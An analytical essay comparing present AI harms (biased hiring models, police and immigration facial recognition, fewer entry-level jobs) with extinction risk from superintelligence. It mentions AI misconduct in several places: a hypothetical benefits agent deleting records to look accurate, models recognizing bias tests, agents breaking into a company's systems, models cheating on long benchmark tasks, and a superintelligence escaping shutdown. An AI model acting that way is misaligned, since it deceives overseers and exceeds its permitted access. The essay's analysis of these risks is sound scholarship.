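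Their doubts about safeguards may also weaken the case for ranking extinction first. They argue that each more powerful generation of AI may bring dangers that the old safeguards cannot handle. If so, the dangerous period may never end, in which case, on Thorstad's model, reducing this century's risk would not have astronomical value.

Each way of surviving also calls for different work. If scientific barriers will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, safety researchers should concentrate on smaller dangers, such as misinformation. If humanity's best hope is a ban, preventing accidents could backfire. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. The example shows how hard it is to know whether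 a particular effort lowers the probability of extinction, though they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about the third way, including the worry that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

Survival stories make it harder to assume that extinction is very unlikely. But a person can accept all this and think extinction quite likely, yet still put present harms first because they believe nobody yet knows how to prevent it.

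### Mistakes in both directions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Vincent Müller for the point that being too cautious and taking too much risk are both harmful. A government that worries too much about superintelligence may delay useful medicines and neglect people whom AI harms now, while one that worries too little may fail to prevent human extinction. The second mistake would be far worse and nobody could correct it, but the first may be much more likely.

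Müller (2025), in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics*, argues that the choice between the two kinds of danger is a false dilemma, because any rational agent considers both short-term and long-term consequences. He thinks the only serious argument for concentrating on one is that the long term is so ethically different that it demands a form of fanaticism, and he finds little support for either part of that claim. He recommends returning to the "normal balance" of expected utility and working on problems in all time periods at once.

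Müller's advice is sensible for a society with many researchers and officials, but it leaves open how to divide the money. Weighing expected utility in the normal way could still favor spending most of it on preventing extinction if the research worked well enough. The answer is usually not all-or-nothing, because the first few grants in a field tend to do more good than later ones.

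## Arguments that the two kinds of danger cannot be ranked separately

Comparing extinction with faulty welfare software treats them as separate dangers, as if money spent on one does nothing to reduce the other. Some researchers reject this because they think that people have sorted AI's dangers badly, that present harms could grow into a catastrophe, or that the same work would reduce both dangers.

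### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Writers on AI often call present harms "near-term" and the dangers of superintelligence "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected several definitions of these labels and found that they mix up four differences:

- Capabilities: whether the AI exists now or would be much more advanced.
- Impacts: how far into the future the effects reach.
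- Certainty: how well people understand the problem.
- Extremity: how large the effects might be.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 for bridging the two sets of concerns, and defined near-term challenges as immediate ones with fairly clear players and parameters. This definition combines timing with certainty, but a problem can be immediate and still poorly understood.

All four differences are matters of degree, and some dangers fit neither label:

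| | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | In use now | Mostly immediate | Fairly high | Many individuals |
| A surveillance state nobody can remove | Perhaps little better than today's | Could last for centuries | Low | A country or the world |
| A superintelligence that kills everyone | Far beyond today's | Permanent | Low | Everyone |

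Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers who think in terms of two camps will neglect dangers like the surveillance state. Today's algorithms, for example, might make some inequalities irreversible or permanently change how much privacy people expect.

The labels also cause misunderstandings. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom is about whether work on the danger is important and feasible today.

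The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to abandon the term "long-term". In 2020, the most ambitious forecast of when AI would transform the world gave a median date three decades away. By 2024, many forecasts were under ten years, and he found it confusing to call something "long-term" when leading experts expected it within the decade. Those forecasts may prove too early, as Good's did, but that is another reason to drop the label, because a danger would otherwise change category whenever someone published a new forecast.

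Better labels would not end the disagreement about priorities. Some people work on the problem of biased software because they want to help people alive today, and others because they think advanced AI is too far away to plan for. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner give only the second group a reason to reconsider.

### How smaller harms could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is that of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning everything into paperclips. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually are significant in total.

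She imagines the world in 2040 to show how this might happen. AI assistants and recommender systems, which choose what people see online, have learned what persuades each user and adapt as the user changes. Fakes are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible, and people cannot be sure a message from a relative is real. Governments use AI to watch their citizens. When citizens resist, governments watch them more closely, and many people stop saying what they think.

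The economy is also fragile. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, too quickly for most workers to retrain. A basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The world has split into two economic blocs, one led by the United States and the other centred on China. Markets are unstable because AI trading systems react to each other so fast.

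Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots begin. Governments try to restore order, but years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

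A society with trusted officials and a stable economy might have survived the same blackout. In Kasirzadeh's chain of events, the earlier harms are therefore part of the cause of the catastrophe, although none would have been enough alone. Her scenario does not require any machine to be superintelligent or have its own goal, so Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion do not count against it.

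The last step is the weakest, because civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but not that the damage is permanent. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that is not existential, and her story supports that version much better. If "existential" mainly means extinction, as Swoboda and colleagues propose, even a permanent collapse would not count if some people survived.

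### Current AI and other catastrophes

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that such AI could be an existential risk factor. This is Ord's term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

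They argue that AI already in use could be a risk factor in several ways. During a pandemic, people have to trust the authorities enough to accept quarantines and vaccines, but social media algorithms can spread misinformation that destroys this trust. An AI arms race between nuclear powers could make a first strike more likely. It could also encourage developers to neglect safety, which would add to the danger from superintelligence.

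Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these connections as arrows in a diagram. Tensions between states affect five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while government surveillance affects only one, a stable repressive regime. They tentatively suggest that tensions between states deserve more research, but call conclusions of this kind "speculative at best". One strong connection could matter more than five weak ones, and nobody has measured any of them. They also mostly leave out how AI could reduce these risks, so their diagram cannot show whether current AI makes existential catastrophe more or less likely overall.

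### Are these chains less speculative than superintelligence?

A critic who objects to the usual arguments about superintelligence as speculative would also have to question Kasirzadeh's story. Its details make it easier to imagine but less probable, because every step has to happen. Even if each of six steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story would have only about a 26% chance of coming true.

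Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does not depend on this story, since harms could accumulate in many ways, but that also makes it hard to test. She proposes to monitor how harms interact, look for early warning signs and build computer simulations. Until researchers do this, it is fair for her to say that there is "no inherent reason" to find her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but that doesn't make either hypothesis probable.

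The arguments about present harms and about superintelligence are speculative at different points. Manipulation and surveillance already exist, so researchers can study how they affect trust, but it is uncertain whether the damage could become irreversible. It is also uncertain whether a superintelligence will ever exist, but if one did and had a dangerous goal, the path to catastrophe would be shorter.

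Even if Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is right, it would not make every present harm a priority. She says that not all of AI's social risks have existential implications. An agency that falsely accuses one woman of fraud, for example, probably does little to weaken civilization. Someone who cares about present harms only because they could lead to collapse would rank her case below the security of the power grid, even though the agency would still owe her compensation.

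### Checkpoints on the way to superintelligence

A different argument for starting with present problems is that solving them would also stop a dangerous superintelligence before it could do much harm. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in Noema magazine in 2023, think people could intervene at many points. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy. It could kill many people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments can refuse to build autonomous ones. It might manipulate people into helping it, but teaching them to recognize manipulation by today's AI would be a defence.

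They conclude that preventing extinction by AI should not be a global priority, although some research on the risk should continue. If the danger became more realistic, people would have advance warning as machines passed the checkpoints.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems that nobody had given it access to, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. The hacking is now easy to imagine, since the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July were far from superintelligent.

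They see more promise in the checkpoint that comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. New AI models have had abilities that their developers did not predict, and competing companies have a reason to play down the risks. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, no leading company paused. That is only one case, and companies might respond differently to clearer signs of danger, but it is evidence against assuming that people will stop in time.

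The physician and retired Air Force colonel Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, makes a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone noticing the danger. He argues that a superintelligence could affect the world only through the systems connected to it, such as weapons, laboratories and power grids. People can already misuse many of these, so he would secure them first. He thinks this work would still be worthwhile against a superintelligence, because even a brilliant plan may require physical supplies that take time to obtain, and people could stop the plan in that time.

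Sotos also tries to calculate how little a superintelligence would add to the danger. Suppose that 3,000 people know how to end civilization with biotechnology and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilization then has an even chance of ending within 231 years. A superintelligence as dangerous as one more such person would shorten this period by only 28 days.

The result depends almost entirely on that last assumption. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, which he says is equivalent to adding 50,000 people. On his formula, that would shorten the 231 years to about 13. He argues that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely, and would come sooner, than a superintelligence that wants to kill everyone. This forecast may be right, but it doesn't follow from his calculation. His advice is sounder than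 his ranking, because better laboratory security protects against both people and machines.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

People can work together for better laboratory security without agreeing on whom they fear most. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend this kind of cooperation for AI policy in general. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a rule without settling the theory behind it. They think such an agreement is suitable when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

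They worry that policymakers will treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups and ignore all of them. Their cautionary example is nanotechnology, where a public quarrel among researchers in the early 2000s may have deprived the field of a chance to influence policy. They cite as a success the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems during the Cold War and helped bring about the 1972 treaty.

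The missile scientists are a better example of cooperation than of agreement without shared reasons, because they shared a theory of nuclear deterrence and taught it to policymakers. The Declaration is closer to what Stix and Maas have in mind. But people who agree only on a rule may disagree again over how to interpret it or pay for it. Two groups could both support a law on "high-risk" AI and then find that one meant software that rejects job applicants, while the other meant systems that might escape human control.

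Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that the two sides discuss their disagreement using methods that companies already apply to other risks. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for changes that could end its business in 20 years. Its managers do not usually treat either risk as a distraction from the other. They estimate how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

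Sætra and Danaher illustrate this with a risk matrix, a chart of likelihood against impact. They tentatively place extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact. Disagreements about the chart, such as whether one side has overestimated the likelihood of extinction, should be easier to discuss than accusations about motives.

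Sætra and Danaher also distinguish assessing a risk from the politics of talking about it. A company may warn of extinction to avoid regulation, but its motive does not determine whether the warning is true. They accept that some critics will refuse to fill in a matrix at all, because those critics see choosing which risks to assess as political in itself.

The matrix gives surveillance one place and runaway AI another, but it cannot show that one might contribute to the other. Sætra and Danaher do say that managers should consider their risks as a whole. But taking Kasirzadeh's hypothesis seriously would require something more like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, with estimates for the arrows.

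### An audit that serves both aims

Sætra and Danaher suggest that both sides might support audits of algorithms. Suppose a law lets independent auditors examine AI systems and requires operators to report serious incidents. An agency uses an AI agent to process benefit claims, and its managers judge the agent by how few errors appear in its records. The auditors discover that the agent has been deleting the records of claims it handled badly.

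This harms the claimants now, because they need those records to appeal. To a researcher who worries about superintelligence, it is also a small example of a machine hiding its actions to score well. The agency has to restore the records in either case, and both sides benefit from the auditors' right to inspect the system.

The auditors would still need different tests for different dangers. They could look for discrimination in hiring software by submitting identical applications under different names and comparing the results. To find out whether an advanced model would resist being switched off, they would have to give it a task and then try to stop it. Some knowledge carries over from one kind of danger to the other. Kasirzadeh's example is interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. Researchers developed it partly to deal with social harms and now also use it in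 work on existential risk.

### When the budget is fixed

Suppose the auditors have enough staff next year to examine a hundred programs that decide welfare claims or to test one very advanced model, but not both. To use invented numbers again, the welfare audits would prevent harm equivalent to 20,000 deaths. Testing the model would lower the probability of extinction by one in 200,000, which would save 40,000 expected lives. If the dangers are separate, the auditors should test the model.

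Now suppose that fairer welfare decisions would also make people trust their government more, and that this would slightly lower the probability of extinction, perhaps by improving the response to a pandemic.

| Further reduction in the probability of extinction from the welfare audits | Total value of the audits, in lives | What the auditors should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | Test the model |
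| 1 in 10 million | 20,800 | Test the model |
| 1 in 250,000 | 52,000 | Audit the welfare programs |

The connection between the dangers reverses the ranking only if it is strong enough, and nobody knows how strong it is. Testing the model might also help people now, for instance by revealing that it gives bad medical advice. The auditors would have to count every effect of each option, whichever kind of danger it concerned, but they could still rank the options.

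Kasirzadeh's own proposals would also require choices about money. She wants researchers to give equal attention to decisive and accumulative risks. She would address decisive risks through central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and accumulative risks through many bodies that monitor different parts of society and share what they find. A government could combine these institutions in one system, as she suggests, but would still have to decide how many people to hire for each.

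Sometimes the two aims conflict even when there is enough money for both. Richards and colleagues give the example of limiting the public release of AI models and training data. This could make sense for preventing an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies. A larger budget would not remove this conflict, because publishing a model lets outside researchers check it for bias but also lets anyone run it without supervision.

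## Evidence on present harms: bias, surveillance and work

Nobody has a number for all the harm that AI does now, like the ones that let the auditors in the fixed-budget example compare their two options. Researchers have instead documented particular harms, using experiments for bias, official records and testimony for surveillance, and payroll and survey data for work.

### The same résumé under two names

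A rejected applicant can rarely tell whether her name counted against her, because she never learns how the employer would have treated the same application under another name. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively White names and others under distinctively Black names. The résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. Nothing else about the applications differed systematically, so the names must have caused the gap. Researchers call this design a correspondence audit, and they now use it to test software.

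Language models can learn the same preference from their training text, since people wrote most of it. Developers then train the models further to behave acceptably, which may remove or reverse the preference.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 language models. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, making 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and asked for a yes or no on offering a phone interview.

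The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, usually gave both candidates in a pair the same answer. But it accepted only the White candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A 2022 field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, although two of those results could be chance. Most of the later models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured men. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove the old bias went too far and that the newest models are becoming neutral. They tested only one model from 2023, so they have little evidence about others from that year. They also note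 that favouring Black names is no fairer than favouring White ones.

### When the model recognizes the test

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, again changing only the name. They asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four people. They planned 36 comparisons between groups. With that many, about two would look significant by chance even if the models were perfectly fair, so they applied a stricter standard, and none of the 36 met it. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap in callbacks was only 0.2 percentage points.

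The two audits conflict less than they appear to. Both tested the same Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by about one point. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged their results over five models, so a gap of that size in one model would change their average by only 0.2 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could detect bias by planting disparities of known size in some of the rankings. They recovered the large disparities accurately but not the smallest, so they could have missed a small bias. The order of the list affected the rankings about as much as a candidate's race did, with candidates listed first gaining about a tenth of a place.

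Models often recognize bias tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models always ranked them equally. When later asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model that recognizes a test might treat real applicants differently, so the researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and their rankings still showed no clear racial preference.

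The researchers nearly mistook a difference between applications for racial bias, an error that audits are designed to prevent. When they reworded their instructions for part of the hiring test, the raw scores seemed to show a racial gap of 0.32 points on the five-point scale. But the Black and White names had been attached to different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of names, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

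Names are only one clue to a person's race. According to the review of earlier research in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), models have made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and the prose of a résumé can reveal an applicant's demographic identity even after the name is removed. A model could therefore pass a name audit and still discriminate. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, but a tool that passes when it scores applicants one at a time may not be fair when it ranks them. Vohra and Ravikiran say their results do not certify any system that employers use.

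It is also unclear how many applicants such systems affect. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use this software. The judge has not decided whether the claims are true, and a company can use the software without letting it reject anyone. But even a small preference matters at that scale. If a program with GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference screened a million Black applicants, about 21,000 would miss an interview they would have had with a White name. Unlike a prejudiced manager at one company, the same program could also turn an applicant away from hundreds.

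### Faces in a London crowd

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to those of stored photographs. It reports a match when two lists are closer than a threshold set by the operator. A looser threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

A 2019 study of 189 facial recognition algorithms, which the South West Londoner cites, found that they were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian faces than White ones. Black women had the highest rate of false matches. Police forces have changed their software since then, and their own records provide some evidence about how newer systems perform.

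London's Metropolitan Police park vans with cameras in busy streets and check every passer-by's face against a watchlist. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the cameras with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that time and gave ten false alerts. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten involved Black people. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

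Whether they are right depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of those people were Black, chance alone would produce at least eight Black people among ten false alerts about 5% of the time. If a fifth were Black, it would do so less than once in 10,000 times. The police say they send the vans to crime hotspots, whose residents may differ from London's population as a whole. The watchlist also matters, because the more Black faces it contains, the more likely a Black passer-by is to resemble someone on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

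Police already had cameras and photographs of wanted people. AI let them compare three million passers-by with a watchlist, which no team of officers could do. This helps police find wanted people sooner, but it also subjects everyone else on the street to an identity check they may not notice. The police scanned more than 3,000 faces for every arrest.

Results from police facial recognition vary widely between places. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), describes a British Transport Police trial that scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. At the Metropolitan Police's arrest rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 100 arrests.

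The Metropolitan Police have since won a court case over the cameras, and their commissioner says the judgment confirms they are acting lawfully. He counts more than 2,100 arrests in total. In its comments on the force's annual report, Big Brother Watch objects that Parliament has never passed a law to govern the technology and that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. False alerts may still have been rare, because the police can put people on a watchlist for other reasons. The judgment does not settle whether each arrest justifies so many scans.

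### A phone that names strangers

Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants, use facial recognition more intrusively. They point a phone at someone, and an app called Mobile Fortify suggests who the person is. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a leaked email told officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know.

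Much of what the app relies on already existed. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and border officials already used biometric checks, mainly at ports of entry. The app lets an agent on the street search by face without first learning the person's name or seeing a document.

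A larger database also makes false matches more likely. If software wrongly matched two different faces once in every 100 million comparisons (an invented figure), comparing a passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people would carry about a one in 10,000 chance of a false match. Comparing her with 1.2 billion images would produce about 12 false matches on average. The app may not search every image each time, but a method that works well with a short watchlist can still fail with a huge database.

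ICE's facial recognition app misidentified a woman whom agents detained during a raid in Oregon. An official of Customs and Border Protection, the agency that developed the app, testified that it produced two different names for her, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. Common Dreams reports that Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, told reporters ICE officials had said an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship if the app contradicts it.

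The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, also complains in its statement on the app (2025) that people cannot opt out and that the agency will keep their data for 15 years, even if they are citizens. It cites a government document for both points. Its letter with other groups (2025) adds that other parts of the Department of Homeland Security do not treat a facial recognition result as definitive. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* describes a man who stayed indoors for days after his encounter and told his father he felt as if he had been kidnapped.

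Agents could stop and detain people long before they had the app, so AI did not cause all of this harm. People also made the decision that a match should outweigh a birth certificate. The same software would do less damage if ICE told its agents to treat a match as a lead and check it against documents. The woman's case shows that the app can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

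AI can reduce employment without anyone losing a job, if companies stop hiring beginners for work that software can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in the records of the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks language models could take over or speed up, a measure economists call exposure to AI.

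Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment was therefore about 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

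Some details fit with AI being responsible. Companies have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but have not dismissed more of them. Employment has fallen most where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, and is flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. The researchers suggest that AI can replace what beginners learned from textbooks more easily than what older colleagues learned from practice.

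The 19% figure is the gap between employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share of these young people who are out of work. For example, 200 of them might be split evenly between exposed jobs and others. If ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead, 90 people are in exposed jobs and 110 are in the rest. Exposed employment is then 18% below the rest, though all 200 people still have jobs. In the ADP sample, total employment of this age group fell by only 1.9%. Much of the harm may therefore fall on people who found work other than what they had trained for.

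People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. This puts a rough upper limit of 60,000 jobs on the shortfall within the sample. Scaling this up to the whole country would be risky, because the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They also compared young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and checked how far other differences between those occupations might explain the result:

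| Differences taken into account | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

The last gap is small enough to be due to chance. The effect of adjusting for education is hard to interpret, because the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, but corrects an error if graduates are struggling for some other reason. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

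### Remote work and the missing spike

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think that many researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, which is harder when everyone works at home. The two explanations are difficult to separate because they apply to many of the same jobs. Software developers, for example, can work from home and use AI for much of their work, while electricians can do neither.

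Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, the share of new hires who were juniors fell by around five percentage points both in occupations much more exposed to AI and in those much better suited to remote work. When they considered the two together, the link with remote work remained, but the link with AI shrank sharply and often disappeared. They estimate that about one in 20 new hires for jobs such as financial analyst has gone to a senior instead of a junior, compared with jobs such as carpenter.

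Timing gives them some support. The economist David Deming observes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The management scholar Peter Cappelli is less convinced, and told Fortune (2026) that the researchers had only indirect measures of remote work and even weaker ones of AI use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work in the table above, and it reduced their gap by only three points. But the two teams measured slightly different things, since one counted young people in jobs and the other calculated the share of new hires who were juniors. Lambert and Schindler's data also stop in 2025 and do not rule out large effects of AI on employment.

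If AI were preventing graduates from finding any work, unemployment should have jumped when the class of 2026 left university. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this using a monthly government survey of American households. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. Because unemployment in this group always rises in summer, they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the four previous years.

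Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Official statistics leave out people who want a job but have stopped looking. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was almost two percentage points higher but still did not rise significantly in 2026. A rise too small for the survey to detect remains possible.

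This result is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now serves coffee counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's survey but is missing from the exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues track. Together, the two sources suggest that young people have had more trouble getting into certain careers, but that this has not left many more graduates without any job. How much of the trouble is due to AI remains unsettled.

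None of this research covers the people who prepare training data for AI systems. Many live in poorer countries, where contractors pay them low wages to label images or to read violent and abusive text so that a model can learn to avoid it. Their problems are poor pay and distressing material rather than a shortage of jobs, so American payroll records and surveys of graduates cannot show how many of them there are or how they fare.

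### Counting incidents

Another way to measure present harms is to collect cases. The AI Incident Database's entry on the woman in Oregon, *Incident 1353*, uses the word "reportedly" once in its title and twice in its description. This caution is sensible because such databases depend heavily on what journalists and others have published.

This makes them a poor guide to how common each harm is. A harm gets into the database only if someone notices it, realizes that AI was involved and makes it public. The woman in Oregon knew that agents had detained her, and an official testified about the app. If software marks down a job applicant because of her name, she will probably never know. Gao and colleagues needed thousands of pairs to find a gap of two percentage points, and no single applicant could have seen it.

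Suppose that one in ten wrongful detentions makes the news, but only one in 10,000 unfair rejections does. A year with 100 wrongful detentions and 50,000 unfair rejections would then add ten detentions and five rejections to a database of news reports. Counting entries would make wrongful detention look twice as common as unfair rejection, when it was 500 times rarer. If the number of entries doubled the following year, that could mean that AI was doing more harm or that more reporters were looking for it. A single entry can also represent either one person or a program that has screened a million people.

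Even a complete list of incidents would not show the total harm without a way to weigh lost job interviews against wrongful detentions. It could include the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, but it would be little help in estimating the size of a catastrophe that has not happened. Critics who say present harms are neglected are right that most of them never reach a database. A law requiring companies and agencies to report serious incidents would help, though they could report only those they noticed.

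## Evidence from current systems on the danger of superintelligence

The behaviour of today's AI systems can count for or against the reasons for expecting a catastrophe from superintelligence. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, thinks it counts against them. He names three phenomena that the argument of Good and Bostrom requires, and writes that by November 2025 nobody had observed any of them:

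- Sustained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep making themselves better without people doing the work.
- Autonomous strategic awareness. El Louadi does not define this, but he seems to mean that a system understands its situation and makes plans that nobody gave it.
- Intractable lethal misalignment, in which a system's goals would lead it to kill people and nobody can correct them.

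He concludes that scholars should assign a low probability to a near-term catastrophe from superintelligence, though he accepts that data up to 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration.

Part of his case is that sixty years have passed since Good's paper without an intelligence explosion. Most of those years are weak evidence. In 1985, for example, no program could do a useful part of an AI researcher's job, so Good's reasoning gave no cause to expect an explosion that year. The recent years are stronger evidence because AI can now do some of that work. Lethal misalignment is also hard to test for, because people might not survive to record it. A fair test has to look for milder signs, such as a system that pursues its goal by means outside its instructions.

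### Has progress sped up?

El Louadi's case against self-improvement rests largely on two graphs. One shows AI's progress from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line with no sudden upturn. He calculated this line from the growth in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, using a known formula for how much models should improve as compute grows. He did not plot test results. If compute grew steadily, the line would be smooth however the models actually performed, so it cannot show that no upturn occurred.

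The other graph compares spending with results. Yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. Smaller gains therefore don't necessarily mean that the models are improving more slowly.

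The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a measure without a fixed maximum. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these figures for programming tasks:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
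| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled in a little over three.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's range for the best public models in early 2026 was 5 to 61 hours. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, its horizon drops from about 12 hours to an hour and a half. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so some of the models' apparent skill at long tasks came from cheating. The tasks also mostly test programming, while a superintelligence would have to excel in virtually every domain.

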